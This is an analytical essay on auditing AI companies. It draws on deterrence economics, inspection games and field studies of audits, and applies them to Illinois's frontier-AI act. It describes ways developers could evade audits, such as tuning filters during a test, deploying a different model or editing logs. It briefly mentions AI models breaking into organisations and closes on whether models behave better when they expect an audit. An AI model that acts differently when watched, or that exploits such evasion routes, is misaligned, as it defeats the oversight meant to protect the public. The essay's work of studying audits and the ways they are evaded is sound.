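Some of these results follow directly from the assumptions, since nobody can catch a company that is honest in every round they check. The auditor in the simulation also knows the true figure, and the company never weighs the gains from cheating against a penalty. Burnat and Davidson don't claim to show how often real companies use these tricks. The simulation is more useful for showing that each remedy works against only some of the tricks. For example, a company can get around secret audit dates with tiny samples, or around a minimum sample size by behaving well only on the dates it knows will be audited.

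### Remedies for AI companies

Checking at random times should be easier for auditors of AI companies than for factory inspectors, because much of the evidence is stored. An auditor can wait until a period is over and then choose which weeks of logs to examine, whereas a factory inspector can't go back and measure last month's exhaust fumes.

Suppose a policy requires a company to scan every AI agent session, and the audit covers 26 weeks. If the auditor always examines the last two weeks, the company can skip the other 24 and pass. If the auditor instead picks three weeks at random after the 26 weeks end, a company that skipped 20 weeks has a 99% chance of being caught. A company that skipped only two weeks has a 22% chance, so the auditor should use software to check every week where possible. The company has to keep complete logs that it can't later alter, which takes storage and means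 holding more of its users' private data.

Logs are less useful for conduct that leaves a misleading record, such as a reviewer closing alerts without reading them. To detect it, an auditor needs to visit unannounced or have permanent access to the company's systems. Surprise visits interrupt work and require auditors who are available at short notice, but they don't have to be frequent if the company can't predict them.

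A model test is harder to keep secret because it usually runs on the developer's servers, where staff could watch it. In a case described in the inspector general's report, Texas gave a company air-quality readings every five minutes, and the company allegedly used them to adjust its emissions so that a nearby monitor detected less pollution. A developer that can see an auditor's questions as they arrive could likewise adjust its filters during the test. To prevent this, the auditor could run the test from ordinary customer accounts, or require the developer to freeze the system beforehand and log any changes.

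Customer accounts can also help auditors check that the audited version is the deployed one. Suppose the auditor sends the same 1,000 dangerous requests through its official account and through accounts that the developer can't link to it. If the model refuses 98% of them on the official account and 90% on the others, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. It may still have an innocent explanation, since developers often run several versions at once, so the auditor should ask the developer about it before making an accusation. The test costs little, but the developer's misuse detection might block the accounts.

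This method doesn't work for models that only employees can use. For those, the auditor could compute a digital fingerprint of the weights it tested and compare it with a fingerprint of the weights on the company's servers. A match rules out a swapped model, but the company could still have changed the instructions, filters or tools around it, so the auditor has to compare those as well. These checks require deeper access than many auditors have, and the company has to make sure nobody can use them to steal the weights.

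Auditors can also copy Zou's method and compare audited with unaudited periods. If a company reviews 98% of alerts on time during audit weeks and 80% in other weeks, the gap suggests that it behaves better when audited. Random timing makes this comparison much more reliable. If the company chooses the audit weeks, it may choose quiet ones, and a product launch could then explain the slower reviews in the other weeks. The comparison takes little work when the logs exist, but it fails if the company can edit the logs for unaudited weeks.

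The auditor therefore also needs data from someone other than the company. In the older cases, it came from satellites and surgeons. For AI companies, it could come from cloud providers' bills, customers' logs or organisations that a model has harmed, such as Hugging Face. Outside data is expensive to collect and often covers only part of what happened. The people who hold it may also not realise that it matters, like the two organisations that hadn't noticed the break-ins by Anthropic's models.

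## Setting the audit rate and the penalty

Even an audit that nobody can predict or evade won't deter a company that expects to gain more from a violation than it would lose by being caught. Becker (1974) built a general theory on this idea in the essay *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968. He assumed that people commit an offence when they expect more benefit from it than from other uses of their time and money. In this theory, offenders can have the same motives as other people but different costs and benefits.

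A company that cares only about money complies if:

gain from violating < audit rate × detection rate × penalty

Suppose a company can save $2 million by skipping a safety test. An auditor examines 40% of companies each year and has a 50% chance of noticing a skipped test. With a fine of $12 million, the expected fine is $2.4 million (0.4 × 0.5 × $12 million), so the company runs the test. If the fine were $8 million, the expected fine would be $1.6 million and the company would skip the test.

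A regulator can halve the audit rate and double the fine without changing the expected fine. Audits use staff and money, whereas a fine mostly moves money from the offender to the government. Becker therefore concluded that if offenders care only about the average outcome, the cheapest policy is a tiny chance of an enormous fine.

Real offenders may also care about risk. A cautious company would fear a 1% chance of a $100 million fine more than a certain fine of $1 million, while a company that likes risk would fear it less. Becker noted a common view among judges that the chance of conviction deters people more than the severity of the punishment, which in his theory would mean that offenders like risk. A start-up that has bet everything on one product may well behave this way, so frequent audits might deter it better than rare, huge fines.

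### The Illinois fine

From 2028, Illinois will require a yearly audit of every large frontier developer, so the audit rate will be 100%. If the auditor has a 50% chance of finding a particular violation, and the company then pays the maximum $1 million for a first violation, the expected fine is $500,000.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). At that rate, the company takes in the expected fine of $0.5 million about every four minutes. If skipping a safety review let it release a model earlier and raised one quarter's revenue by 0.1%, the extra revenue would be $17 million, or 34 times the expected fine. Even if only a tenth of that were profit, it would be more than the expected fine.

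Better auditing can't close this gap, because even a company certain to be caught pays at most $1 million. The true expected fine is probably lower than $0.5 million, since the Attorney General has to sue and win, and the amount depends on how severe the violation was.

Repeated violations could cost much more, because each one after the first carries a fine of up to $3 million. If a company skipped ten reviews and the auditor had an independent 50% chance of finding each one, the expected fine could reach about $13 million. This assumes that a court would treat each skipped review as a separate violation and not as part of one continuing failure, which the act doesn't specify.

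California's maximum is also $1 million, and New York has the same two maximums as Illinois, according to Latham & Watkins. The EU's maximum is 3% of global turnover, which would be about $2 billion for a company earning $17 billion a quarter. Even a 1% chance of paying that would outweigh a gain of $17 million, though actual fines may be far below the maximum.

Companies have other reasons to comply:

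- **Customers** may leave after a bad audit report. If they took away just 0.2% of one quarter's revenue, Anthropic would lose $34 million. With a 50% chance of detection, that would cancel out the expected gain of $17 million. But the developer writes the public summary and redacts the report, and customers may not care about a missed review.
- **Victims** may sue. The Illinois General Assembly gave nobody the right to sue over violations of the act itself, but left remedies under other laws intact. A separate bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), proposed to shield developers from liability for critical harms that they hadn't caused intentionally or recklessly, if they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A shield like that would weaken this deterrent.
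- **Regulators** may restrict a release. If a new model brought in a tenth of Anthropic's revenue, each week of delay would cost about $130 million.

Illinois has only a weak version of the last of these. From 2027, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a yearly disclosure statement. The statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and the act doesn't require the developer to pass an audit before filing it. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

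### Why a higher penalty may not reduce violations

Becker's condition treats the audit rate as fixed, but auditors may respond to what companies do. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, compared a person deciding whether to go out when it might rain with a driver deciding whether to speed. People's plans don't affect the chance of rain, but police have less reason to patrol a road where nobody speeds. He analysed the driver's problem as a game between the police and the public, now usually called an inspection game.

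Suppose a company decides whether to violate a rule while an auditor decides whether to audit the company, and neither knows the other's choice. The company gains 2 from violating. An audit costs the auditor 1 and has a 50% chance of catching a violation. If the auditor catches one, the company pays a penalty of 10, and the auditor values the catch at 10. The table shows the average results.

| | Auditor audits | Auditor doesn't audit |
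|---|---|---|
| Company violates | Company −3, auditor 4 | Company 2, auditor 0 |
| Company complies | Company 0, auditor −1 | Company 0, auditor 0 |

In every cell, one side would do better by changing its choice. If the auditor always audits, the company complies, so the audits waste money. If the auditor then stops, the company starts violating, and auditing becomes worthwhile again. The only equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, is for both to be unpredictable.

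Let a be the audit rate. A company that violates gets 2 − a × 0.5 × 10, or 2 − 5a, on average, and one that complies gets 0. The two payoffs are equal when a = 0.4. Every company would violate at a lower audit rate, and none would at a higher one.

Let v be the share of companies that violate. Each audit brings the auditor v × 0.5 × 10 − 1, or 5v − 1, on average. This is zero when v = 0.2. If fewer companies violated, the auditor would stop auditing, and if more did, the auditor would audit everyone.

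In equilibrium, the auditor therefore audits 40% of companies, and 20% of companies violate. In general:

audit rate = gain / (detection rate × penalty)

violation rate = audit cost / (detection rate × value of a catch)

The penalty affects only the audit rate. Doubling it halves auditing and leaves violations unchanged.

| Change | Audit rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 20% |
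| Penalty doubles to 20 | 20% | 20% |
| Gain from violating halves to 1 | 20% | 20% |
| Audit cost halves to 0.5 | 40% | 10% |
| Detection rate doubles to 100% | 20% | 10% |
| Value of a catch doubles to 20 | 40% | 10% |

Suppose the penalty doubles. With 40% of companies still facing an audit, a violator now loses 2 on average, so companies stop violating. Auditors find nothing and cut back. Once they audit fewer than 20% of companies, violating becomes profitable again, and violations rise until auditing is just worth its cost. That happens when 20% of companies are violating, the same share as before, because a higher penalty doesn't make an audit cheaper or more rewarding for the auditor.

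The higher penalty still saves money by halving the number of audits. But the auditor catches only half as many violators, 2% of all companies instead of 4%. Tsebelis pointed out that rewarding people for obeying the law has the same weakness as punishing them harder, which is why halving the gain doesn't reduce violations in the table either.

*Penalty and Crime* (Tsebelis, 1993) gets the same result when each player lacks some information about the other, and when the players have more than two options. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar tension when an AI model in training takes the company's place and another model audits its answers.

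One objection is that a penalty can also affect the auditor's payoff. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) calls the paradox misleading for tax evasion because the two sides' payoffs aren't independent. A tax authority that keeps the fines it collects, for instance, gains more from each catch when fines go up. If the auditor in the example keeps the fine, doubling it also doubles the value of a catch, and the violation rate falls to 10%. In Illinois, fines go into a fund named after the Attorney General, so higher fines might encourage the Attorney General to sue, but they wouldn't give the private auditor more reason to look for violations.

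Real companies and auditors may also never settle into the equilibrium. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) models inspectors and citizens who imitate each other's strategies. In very large populations, the rates of inspection and violation keep oscillating. In simulations with limited numbers of players, higher penalties do reduce violations, which resolves the paradox. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, the exact equilibrium probably predicts their behavior poorly, but auditors could still relax when they stop finding violations.

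Illinois's yearly audits prevent part of this, because an auditor can't skip a year when a company looks well behaved. But after several clean reports, the audit team might read fewer records and interview fewer people, which would lower the detection rate while the audit rate stayed at 100%.

### Committing to an audit rate

The paradox disappears if the auditor announces an audit rate in advance and sticks to it. Suppose the auditor in the example commits to auditing 41% of companies. A company that violates would then gain 2 but face an expected penalty of 2.05 (0.41 × 0.5 × 10), so every company complies.

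| | Audit rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| No commitment, penalty of 10 | 40% | 20% |
| No commitment, penalty of 20 | 20% | 20% |
| Commitment, penalty of 10 | 41% | 0% |
| Commitment, penalty of 20 | 21% | 0% |

Raising the audit rate by one percentage point eliminates all the violations. Higher penalties are also useful again, because they let the auditor halve the number of audits without increasing violations.

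The hard part is keeping to the announced audit rate. When every company complies, each audit costs 1 and finds no violations, so the auditor is tempted to cancel the rest. If companies expect this, some will violate the rules. Somebody else therefore has to hold the auditor to the rate, for example by writing it into law, funding the audits several years in advance and publishing how many took place.

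Auditors who are judged on how many violators they catch may also resist the commitment. In the example, they would break even without it and lose 0.41 per company with it. But the public may prefer it. If each violation does harm worth 10, the commitment reduces the combined cost of harm and audits from 2.4 per company (0.2 × 10 + 0.4 × 1) to 0.41. This is a good reason for legislators to set a minimum audit rate themselves.

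The auditor should announce the rate but not the dates, so that companies can't comply only when an audit is due.

Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, found a similar advantage from commitment in audits of data deletion. European and Chinese laws let people ask a company to delete their personal data, but an AI model trained on the data may retain its influence. Removing that influence, called machine unlearning, tends to make the model perform worse. The paper analyzes a game in which a company chooses how thoroughly to unlearn the data and an auditor chooses how many tests to run. Auditing is more cost-effective when the auditor discloses the number of tests before the company decides. In experiments using real data, this disclosure also made the company better off.

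In the same theoretical model, the auditor can sometimes test less as deletion requests increase. Removing twice as much data equally thoroughly does four times as much damage to the AI system's performance in this model, so companies delete data less thoroughly when they get many requests. Less thorough deletion is easier to detect with fewer tests. Testing less in this case minimises the auditor's combined losses from violations and testing, but it doesn't mean that people's data is better protected. A regulator who cares mainly about privacy might want to test more.

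### Auditing reports at random

Auditors often have to decide which reports to check. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies lenders who can learn a borrower's true income only by paying to verify it. If the lender must either always or never verify a given report, the best contract resembles ordinary debt, in which the borrower repays a fixed amount and the lender investigates only when the borrower claims to be unable to pay. The paper also shows that verifying at random can be cheaper. *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (Mookherjee and Png, 1989) extends this to a general argument for random audits.

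For example, suppose developers must report whether each new model is dangerous, and a "dangerous" report obliges them to add safeguards costing 2. An audit costs 1 and always reveals the truth, and the penalty for a false "safe" report is 10. Auditing slightly more than 20% of "safe" reports at random is enough to deter false ones, because the expected penalty then exceeds the 2 a developer would save by lying. "Dangerous" reports need no audit, since developers gain nothing by exaggerating the danger.

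Mookherjee and Png also found that the best scheme rewards people when an audit shows they were honest. In the example, the regulator could charge 0.33 for every "safe" report and pay 2 to each developer that passes an audit. If the auditor checks one report in six, honest developers break even on average. Dishonest ones pay the charge but never receive the reward, so auditing about 17% of reports is enough to deter them, instead of 20%. This reduces the number of audits only slightly, but the reward also compensates honest companies for the trouble of an audit.

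*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies audits in which the people filing reports respond in whichever way is worst for the auditor. Its main example is an American benefit available only to people with less than $2,000 in countable assets. The agency commits to an audit rate for each kind of claim, and applicants then decide whether to lie.

In a simple case, an applicant entitled to a payment of 1 can claim 2 instead, and pays a penalty of 4 if caught. At an audit rate of 25%, the applicant does equally well by lying or being honest. In the worst case, all these applicants lie, and the agency's average payoff per applicant is 0.25. Just above 25%, they are all honest and the payoff is almost 1.9. An auditor should therefore set the audit rate somewhat above the calculated rate, especially when the gain from violating is uncertain. In the earlier example,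 a company that gains 4 from violating instead of 2 would still violate at an audit rate of 41%, and deterring it would take a rate above 80%.

Das and colleagues prove that when the agency commits in advance, higher penalties and cheaper audits never make it worse off. They also find that the agency gains nothing by waiting to see the mix of claims before setting its audit rates. That result assumes a very large number of applicants, none of whom can noticeably affect the mix. It may not hold for five or six AI developers, since one company's report could change the mix substantially.

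### Auditing past violators more often

Auditors can also use a company's record to decide how often to audit it. In *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted*, Harrington (1988) tried to explain why American factories mostly obeyed pollution rules even though regulators rarely inspected or fined them. In his scheme, the regulator sorts companies into an ordinary group and a group it inspects more often. A company caught breaking the rules moves to the second group and can leave only by passing inspections.

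Suppose violating is worth 2 a year, the detection rate is 50%, and the law limits fines to 3. Even if the auditor examined every company every year, the expected fine would be 1.5, so every company would violate.

Now suppose the auditor examines 10% of ordinary companies and all watched companies each year, and each clean audit gives a watched company a 20% chance of returning to the ordinary group. Ordinary companies still violate, because their expected fine is only 0.15, but watched companies now comply. If watched companies value future years as much as the current one, their 20% chance of returning is worth about 1.5, and they lose it if they are caught. Their expected loss from violating is therefore about 0.5 × (3 + 1.5), or 2.2, which is more than the gain of 2.

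In the long run, about 20% of companies are in the watched group and comply, and the auditor examines 28% of all companies a year. Auditing all companies at the same rate, even 100%, would have produced no compliance. The scheme gets more compliance from a small fine, but 80% of companies still commit violations, so it suits minor violations better than ones that could cause a catastrophe.

Illinois raises the maximum fine for repeat violations but requires one audit a year of every company, regardless of its record. A regulator could add unannounced audits for companies with recent violations and reduce them after several clean years. A company with a clean record may just be good at hiding violations, so the auditor should keep auditing some of these companies at random. Extra audits for companies that report their own mistakes would discourage honest reporting.

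### When fines can't do the job

A regulator can't collect a fine larger than what the violator has. Suppose a small developer gains $20 million from a violation and has a 5% chance of being caught. The fine would have to exceed $400 million to deter it. If the developer has only $100 million, it expects to lose at most $5 million, so Becker's combination of a tiny chance of being caught and an enormous fine doesn't work. The regulator would have to raise the chance of catching the developer above 20%, or use other penalties. Becker discussed prison and restrictions on people's occupations, but noted that most such punishments cost society more than fines do.

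When the possible harm is extreme, even the largest developers don't have enough assets to pay for it. Suppose a missing safeguard creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of $1 trillion in damage, which is an expected harm of $1 billion. A developer worth $100 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $100 million. It would gain from leaving out the safeguard if doing so brought in $200 million, even if courts always made it pay everything it had. Money also can't compensate people who have died. For risks like these, regulators should penalise the missing safeguard before any harm occurs, or block the release until an auditor has confirmed that the safeguard works.

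Raising penalties has its own cost when auditors make mistakes. If auditors sometimes wrongly accuse companies that complied, complying no longer guarantees that a company avoids the fine. The condition for deterrence becomes:

gain from violating < audit rate × (detection rate − false positive rate) × penalty

In the inspection game example, a false positive rate of 10% reduces the expected extra cost of violating from 2.05 to 1.64, so an audit rate of 41% no longer deters anyone. To deter violations, the auditor would have to examine more than half of all companies, and it would wrongly punish some honest ones. Adding tests can raise the false positive rate, because the auditor in Lin and colleagues' model finds a violation if the company fails any one test. If each test wrongly failed an honest company 1% of the time, the company would fail at least one of 20 independent tests 18% of the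 time.

Companies can also break a rule through an honest mistake, and very high fines for such mistakes might lead them to keep fewer records or hide problems from their auditors. The Illinois act protects developers who make a false statement about risk or compliance if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It has no such exception for developers who fail to follow their own safety framework, although the fine depends on the severity of the violation. A developer worried about being fined for mistakes therefore has another reason to promise as little as possible in its framework.

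## What field studies show about the threat of an audit

Real people respond less neatly than the players in the inspection game, where committing to an audit rate one percentage point higher ended all violations. Researchers have measured how people react to audits, inspections and fines in several countries, often by choosing at random who would face one. In Indonesia, the threat of an audit cut the money missing from road projects by almost a third. In India, doubling the rate of factory inspections barely improved compliance, and in Israel a small fine made parents break a rule more often.

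Expecting an audit can deter violations, and going through one may also change what people do later, which economists call specific deterrence. To measure the effect of expecting an audit, researchers have to announce it to some people and check their conduct before the auditor makes them correct anything. To measure the effect of a past audit, they compare people who were audited with similar people who faced the same risk but were not audited.

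### Expecting an audit

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800, more than its usual yearly budget, and local officials could steal some of this by overstating what they had bought. Normally, a village had a 4% chance of a government audit. In 283 randomly chosen villages, officials learned before construction began that an audit was certain and that the auditors would present their findings at a public meeting.

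After the villages finished the roads, Olken's engineers dug ten holes in each road to estimate how much material it contained. His team also asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages, and built four short test roads to learn how much material is lost during honest construction. Olken measured missing money as the difference between what the village reported spending and what the team estimated the road had cost.

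| Gap between the accounts and the engineers' estimate | Ordinary villages | Villages promised an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost of the road | 27.7% | 19.2% |
| Quantities of materials and labour | 27.6% | 20.7% |
| Prices and wages | −1.8% | −1.6% |

The promise of an audit reduced missing money by about 8 percentage points, or 30%. The engineers took their measurements before the final audits, so the reduction came from expecting an audit. Auditors had already visited one village in each subdistrict during construction to show that the threat was real, but those villages didn't do significantly better than the rest. The size of the effect is less certain. For the roads alone, estimates ranged from 4.8 to 8.5 points depending on the statistical method, and the lowest could be due to chance. With culverts and other side works included, the estimate was about 9 points under every method.

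Almost 20% of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. The auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but most were procedural, such as a badly kept ledger or missing receipts, and few if any would have supported a prosecution. So the chance of punishment was far lower than the chance of an audit. Officials with more to lose responded more strongly. Olken's estimates imply that an audit would have reduced missing money to about 6% where the village head faced re-election within two years.

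Some officials may also have switched to a kind of favouritism that the auditors didn't check. Relatives of the person running the project were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on it in villages promised an audit than in the others. This is a large difference, since only 30% of all households surveyed had such work. But officials worried about an audit might instead have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard.

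An audit cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468 per village. Olken suspected that an audit rate of 25% or 50% might achieve most of the benefit for less money, but he tested only 4% and 100%.

A Brazilian experiment gives his suspicion weak support. In May 2009 the federal audit office told 120 municipalities that it would pick 30 of them at random for an audit a year later. According to a summary in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017), this raised their risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points and reduced the share of local purchases involving waste or corruption by about 20%. In Indonesia, an increase in risk almost five times as large brought a reduction only about 1.5 times as large. The comparison is rough because the two experiments measured different things in different countries.

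Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, measured how past audits and the threat of future ones affected the tax returns of over 40,000 people in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves. Both the audits and the letters significantly affected the income that people reported themselves, but not the income that somebody else had already reported to the authority.

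### Having had an audit

People have to guess the audit rate and the penalty, so a past audit may convince them that the risk is higher than they thought. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) point out that the basic economic model of tax compliance leaves out this effect because it assumes that people know the rate and the penalty for certain.

Brazil is a good place to test this idea. Since 2003 the federal audit office has chosen municipalities by public lottery and sent auditors to examine how they spent federal money. The number of lotteries has varied from one to seven a year, partly because of the federal budget, so mayors can't know their risk in advance. By early 2015 the office had audited 1,949 municipalities, some more than once. Avis and colleagues compared municipalities that had been audited before with those drawn for the first time in the same lottery.

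The auditors found 7.9% fewer acts of corruption in the municipalities that had been audited before. Typical examples were fake receipts and payments for unfinished public works. The earlier audits had no measurable effect on mismanagement, such as badly completed paperwork.

Mayors also seem to have learned from audits elsewhere. Each audit of a neighbouring municipality reduced corruption by 7.5% in municipalities with a local AM radio station, but had no visible effect in those without local media. An audit also made later police action or a conviction about 20% more likely. Avis and colleagues fitted a model to the data and attributed 72% of the reduction in corruption to mayors' fear of legal consequences.

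One weakness is that the measure of corruption came from the auditors, so mayors who had been through one audit might have become better at hiding corruption from the next. Officials in Indonesia couldn't fool Olken's engineers by tidying their accounts. Avis and colleagues looked for signs of better concealment and found none, but successful concealment is hard to rule out.

Ferrali and Kim, in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, found that the same audits, by contrast, brought little lasting reduction in corruption among the civil servants who work under Brazil's mayors. Management improved, but only for four years and only in highly corrupt municipalities. The small effect on corruption is surprising because corrupt civil servants can face severe penalties too. Perhaps they thought that prosecutors were mainly interested in mayors.

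The effect of an audit can also fade. In Puerto Rico, audit reports published just before an election reduced corruption, but the improvement had disappeared by later rounds of audits.

The effect has lasted much longer among American taxpayers. NBER's *Comparative Returns on IRS Audits by Income Groups* summarises a study by Boning, Hendren and colleagues of in-person audits by the IRS, the federal tax authority. The average audit cost $6,418 and initially brought in $14,283. To measure later effects, the researchers used audits that the IRS had assigned at random. Audited taxpayers paid more tax for at least the next 14 years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and this extra tax was worth around three times the amount collected in the audit. An agency that counted only the initial payment would therefore miss about three quarters of the revenue.

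Some of this extra revenue may come more from learning the rules than from fear. A taxpayer who learns from an audit that a deduction isn't allowed may stop claiming it.

In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not inspected. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for compensating injured workers. The researchers found no sign that the inspections reduced employment, wages or sales.

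An inspector who makes a factory put a guard on a saw prevents injuries even if the owner never worries about another visit. The study therefore measures the combined effect of correcting hazards and deterring new ones. It leaves out any effect of expecting an inspection, because the workplaces that were not inspected had faced the same chance of inspection. If that prospect had already made both groups safer, the programme as a whole did more good than the comparison suggests.

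### Information that comes from someone else

Danish taxpayers evaded almost no tax on income that a third party, such as an employer, had reported to the tax authority, but evasion was substantial on income they reported themselves. Third parties report most Danish income, so overall evasion was modest. Kleven and colleagues attribute this mainly to the difficulty of cheating on income the authority already knows about, and less to Danes being unusually honest.

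Suppose an employee earns 400,000 kroner but declares 350,000, which would save 20,000 kroner in tax. The employer has already reported the full amount to the tax authority, so a computer can find the difference without an audit, and any penalty above 20,000 kroner would make underreporting unprofitable. If the same 50,000 kroner came from private customers in cash, the authority might have only a 5% chance of discovering it, and the penalty would have to exceed 400,000 kroner (20,000 / 0.05) to have the same effect.

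The audits and threatening letters had no effect on income reported by third parties because there was hardly any evasion left to deter.

Something similar happened in Indonesia. An auditor could easily find out what a truckload of sand cost by asking another supplier, and officials reported prices honestly even in villages that didn't expect an audit. They cheated on quantities, which were hard to check once the material was in the road.

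Third-party data could make some violations very difficult for AI companies. If cloud providers had to report how much computing power each customer used, a developer that rented its computers would struggle to hide a training run large enough to fall under the Illinois act. This would work less well for a developer that owned its data centres, because it would be reporting on itself. Third parties may also report dishonestly. An employer and employee can agree to lie, and a cloud provider may be reluctant to expose one of its largest customers.

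Other violations leave no record outside the company. A computing bill can show that an AI agent ran, but not whether an employee read the alert it set off. So a regulator could use third-party reports for the facts they cover and save its auditors' time for the rest.

### Extra inspections with little effect

More frequent inspections did little to raise compliance in Gujarat, the Indian state where reforming private audits had cut pollution. In a separate experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018) worked with the state regulator to double the inspection rate for some factories and assign the extra inspections at random. J-PAL gives the sample as 960 plants. The regulator became more than twice as likely to inspect these factories and to cite them for violations, so the programme would have looked successful if judged only by inspections and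 citations. But compliance rose only slightly, and the regulator found no more extreme polluters than before.

The regulator usually targeted the plants it expected to be dirtiest. It might visit those plants ten times a year, but it visited half of all plants less than once a year. It also saved its costly punishments mainly for extreme polluters, so most of the extra visits went to plants that had little to fear from them. According to Duflo and colleagues, the average inspection in the group with extra visits cost the plant about half as much as one in the ordinary group.

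Duflo and colleagues fitted a model to the data and estimated that the inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. The regulator achieved this despite having poor information on pollution, and better information would presumably have improved its choices.

The experiment is good evidence against spreading inspections evenly when the worst violators are fairly easy to recognise and minor violations go unpunished. It is weaker evidence against random inspections in general, and those in California reduced injuries.

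The choice of whom to audit also matters in American tax audits. An additional dollar spent on audits initially brought in about $1 from people with below-average incomes and nearly $9 from the very richest taxpayers.

### When checks and fines backfire

Audits and penalties may also weaken people's other reasons for following a rule, which economists call crowding out. The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. When parents collected their children late, a teacher had to stay behind. The researchers first counted late parents for four weeks. Six of the centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels (a few dollars) for arriving more than ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing.

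Lateness at the six centres rose to almost twice its earlier level and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Gneezy and Rustichini argue that parents had felt obliged to be on time, but once there was a fine, they treated the extra care as a service with a low price. Removing the fine didn't restore the sense of obligation.

This study tested a small fine rather than an audit. The teachers already knew which parents were late, so the fine didn't change the chance of detection. Nobody tested a large fine of, say, 500 shekels, which might well have got parents to arrive on time. The sample was also small, and the result may not apply to companies, which don't have a parent's guilt about keeping a teacher waiting.

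Still, regulators should take the risk of a small fine seriously. For a parent earning 5,000 shekels a month, a 10-shekel fine is 0.2% of income, and the maximum Illinois fine for a first violation is an even smaller share of Anthropic's monthly revenue. Some employees at AI companies presumably follow their company's safety framework because they believe in it. If managers start to discuss a skipped review as a $1 million expense, those employees may find it harder to object.

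People also differ in how much they respond to checks. *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) reports an experiment with call-centre staff who asked for donations. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*, the 768 staff worked for an American telemarketing company on behalf of a non-profit. Callers could claim donations that nobody had promised, and the company caught some of these false claims by phoning the supposed donors. The researchers varied the rate of checking while the staff did their normal work.

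Many of the callers cheated more when the company checked less, as Becker's theory predicts, but many others didn't change their behaviour. Innovation Growth Lab reports that those who cheated more tended to see their employer as unfair or uncaring. It puts the difference between the two groups' responses at 78%, measured by the ratio of bad calls to good ones.

Treating staff well may partly substitute for checking on them, but nobody randomly assigned callers to feel unfairly treated. People who are inclined to cheat may also be more inclined to describe their boss as unfair.

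Official audits might also make other people less vigilant. Olken had also encouraged villagers in some places to attend the meetings where officials explained their spending. On average, this did little to reduce missing money. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed his data and found that the encouragement substantially reduced missing money in villages that weren't expecting an audit, but had no effect in villages that were. Villagers may have seen less point in asking awkward questions when professionals were coming to check. If employees and outside researchers also become less vigilant once an AI company has an auditor, the audit will lose part of its benefit.

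### Applying the results to AI companies

In the studies where the threat of an audit improved behavior, people believed the auditor would come, could easily change their conduct, and faced a consequence they cared about. A large AI developer in Illinois will meet the first two conditions from 2028. The third is doubtful because the fines are so small, so the developer's position is somewhat like that of a moderately polluting factory in Gujarat. The Indonesian villages show that formal punishment isn't essential, since prosecutions there were rare and officials mainly risked embarrassment and losing re-election. AI companies also care about their reputations, but their customers won't hear the findings directly from the auditor, as the villagers did at village meetings.

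A past audit might also affect the Illinois developers differently. Brazilian mayors and American taxpayers could learn from an audit that audits were more likely than they had thought, but the Illinois developers will already know that they face one every year. They can learn from the first audit how much the auditor notices and whether the Attorney General acts on it. If the auditor misses an obvious violation, the company may behave worse the following year, so it would make sense for the state to examine the first round of reports especially closely.

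Vague rules could weaken the effect further. The Indonesian auditors mostly found faults in paperwork, even though they were looking for something as definite as stolen money. Villages with better paperwork scores did have less money missing, but nobody has shown that AI companies with tidier safety records have safer models. If they don't, companies could respond to the threat of an audit by improving their records and little else. They could also move risky work outside the audit's scope. Indonesian officials may have done something similar by hiring relatives. For example, a company whose framework covers only finished models might do more of its risky work with unfinished ones.

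The size of the effects matters most when a violation could do irreversible harm. Reducing theft from a road project by 30% is a good result, because the village gets a better road and can audit the next one. If a violation could kill thousands of people, a 30% reduction in its probability would be very valuable, but the remaining 70% of the risk would still be unacceptable. A company also can't learn from an audit in time if its first serious violation causes a catastrophe.

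It will be hard to find out whether audits deter serious violations by AI companies. Suppose six developers each have a 10% chance of a serious violation every year, and audits reduce this by 30%, as in Indonesia. The average number of violations falls from 0.6 to 0.42 a year. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing this improvement from luck, researchers would need about 250 years of records without audits and another 250 years with them. Even if audits reduce violations on average, one of the six companies might respond as little as the least responsive callers did, which would leave a sixth of the industry undeterred.

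Minor violations are common enough to study. A company could choose half of its research teams at random, tell them that an auditor will check every alert they review in the next three months, and compare the two halves. Olken promised audits to whole subdistricts because officials in neighbouring villages talk to each other. A company should likewise assign teams that work closely together to the same group. The experiment would cost little and could test audit rates of 25% and 50% as well as 100%. But employees who review alerts more promptly when they expect an audit might not resist pressure to release a dangerous model, so a good result would be only weak evidence about the violations that matter most.

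## Whether AI models behave better when they expect an audit

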